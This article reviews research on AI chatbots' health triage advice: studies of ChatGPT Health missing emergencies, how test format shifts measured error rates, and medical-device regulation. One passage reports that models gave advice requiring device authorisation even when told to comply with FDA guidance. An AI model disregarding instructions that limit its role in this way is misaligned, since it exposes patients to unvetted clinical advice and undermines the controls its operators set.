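Mistakes can do the most harm in triage, which is advice on how urgently to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

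That figure attracted wide attention, but it rests on four case descriptions covering two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies. It apparently recognised well-known emergencies but missed those where the danger depended on how the illness was developing. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few cases at the extremes, but they did not test this.

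They also found that a banner offering help from a crisis line appeared unpredictably. For a man who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none when the message also gave normal laboratory results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the original cases on six general-purpose models. With the original prompt, the models understated the urgency of the four emergency descriptions in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages by choosing one letter. Every free answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which graders had to put in the less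 urgent category because the scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now".

The format could also push the error rate the other way. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency level in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. The 52% rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It may still be right for ChatGPT Health under those exact conditions, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because they had no access to it in Australia.

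Later tests also found errors, though at lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 missed emergencies across 15 chatbots and 112 case descriptions. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 answers, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed the mistakes.

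### Rules based on intended use

Medical device law usually depends on a product's intended purpose. A language model can fall outside US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules if its maker did not design it for medical purposes or to replace clinical judgement, according to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. US law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the reasons for its advice, but this exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

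General-purpose models fit these categories badly because the same product can explain a recipe and recommend emergency treatment. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether instructions could stop two popular models from giving the sort of advice that would require authorisation as a medical device. The models readily gave such advice even when told to comply with the FDA's guidance. At the time, the FDA had authorised no language model for clinical decision support. A disclaimer can therefore state a limit that affects neither the model's output nor how people use it.

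Treating every chatbot as a medical device would create a different problem. Regulators expect a maker to show that a device is safe and to control later changes. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that the FDA's guidance on planned changes lets a maker get advance approval for limited updates. A new general-purpose model would hardly count as a limited update, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's free model after two months in the spring of 2026.

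Providers reply that their products inform people and leave decisions to doctors, that the models are improving quickly, and that physicians already prefer the models' answers to those of other physicians. The models are improving, and a regulator who delayed this could also cause harm, especially to people who cannot easily see a doctor. But a good answer does not guarantee that the reader will make a good decision. In Bean's experiment, people who did not use a chatbot did at least as well as those who did.

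Ramaswamy and colleagues answer the point about intended use by arguing that people with emergencies will consult a chatbot whatever its disclaimer says, so it works as a triage tool in practice. OpenAI's own documents support this. The company said in January that physicians had helped to shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and its health benchmarks grade whether a model sends people to a doctor when it should. Outside tests of triage are therefore relevant, though OpenAI can still dispute their methods, because the company trains and grades its models on the same task.

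Evaluators agree more about what to do than about the error rates. Bean and colleagues want companies to test health chatbots with a wide range of real users before release, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest safety requirements like those for medical devices. For now, public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing with real users. InclusionMed reviewed 388 candidate benchmarks, and none of the five it used is mainly about helping patients.
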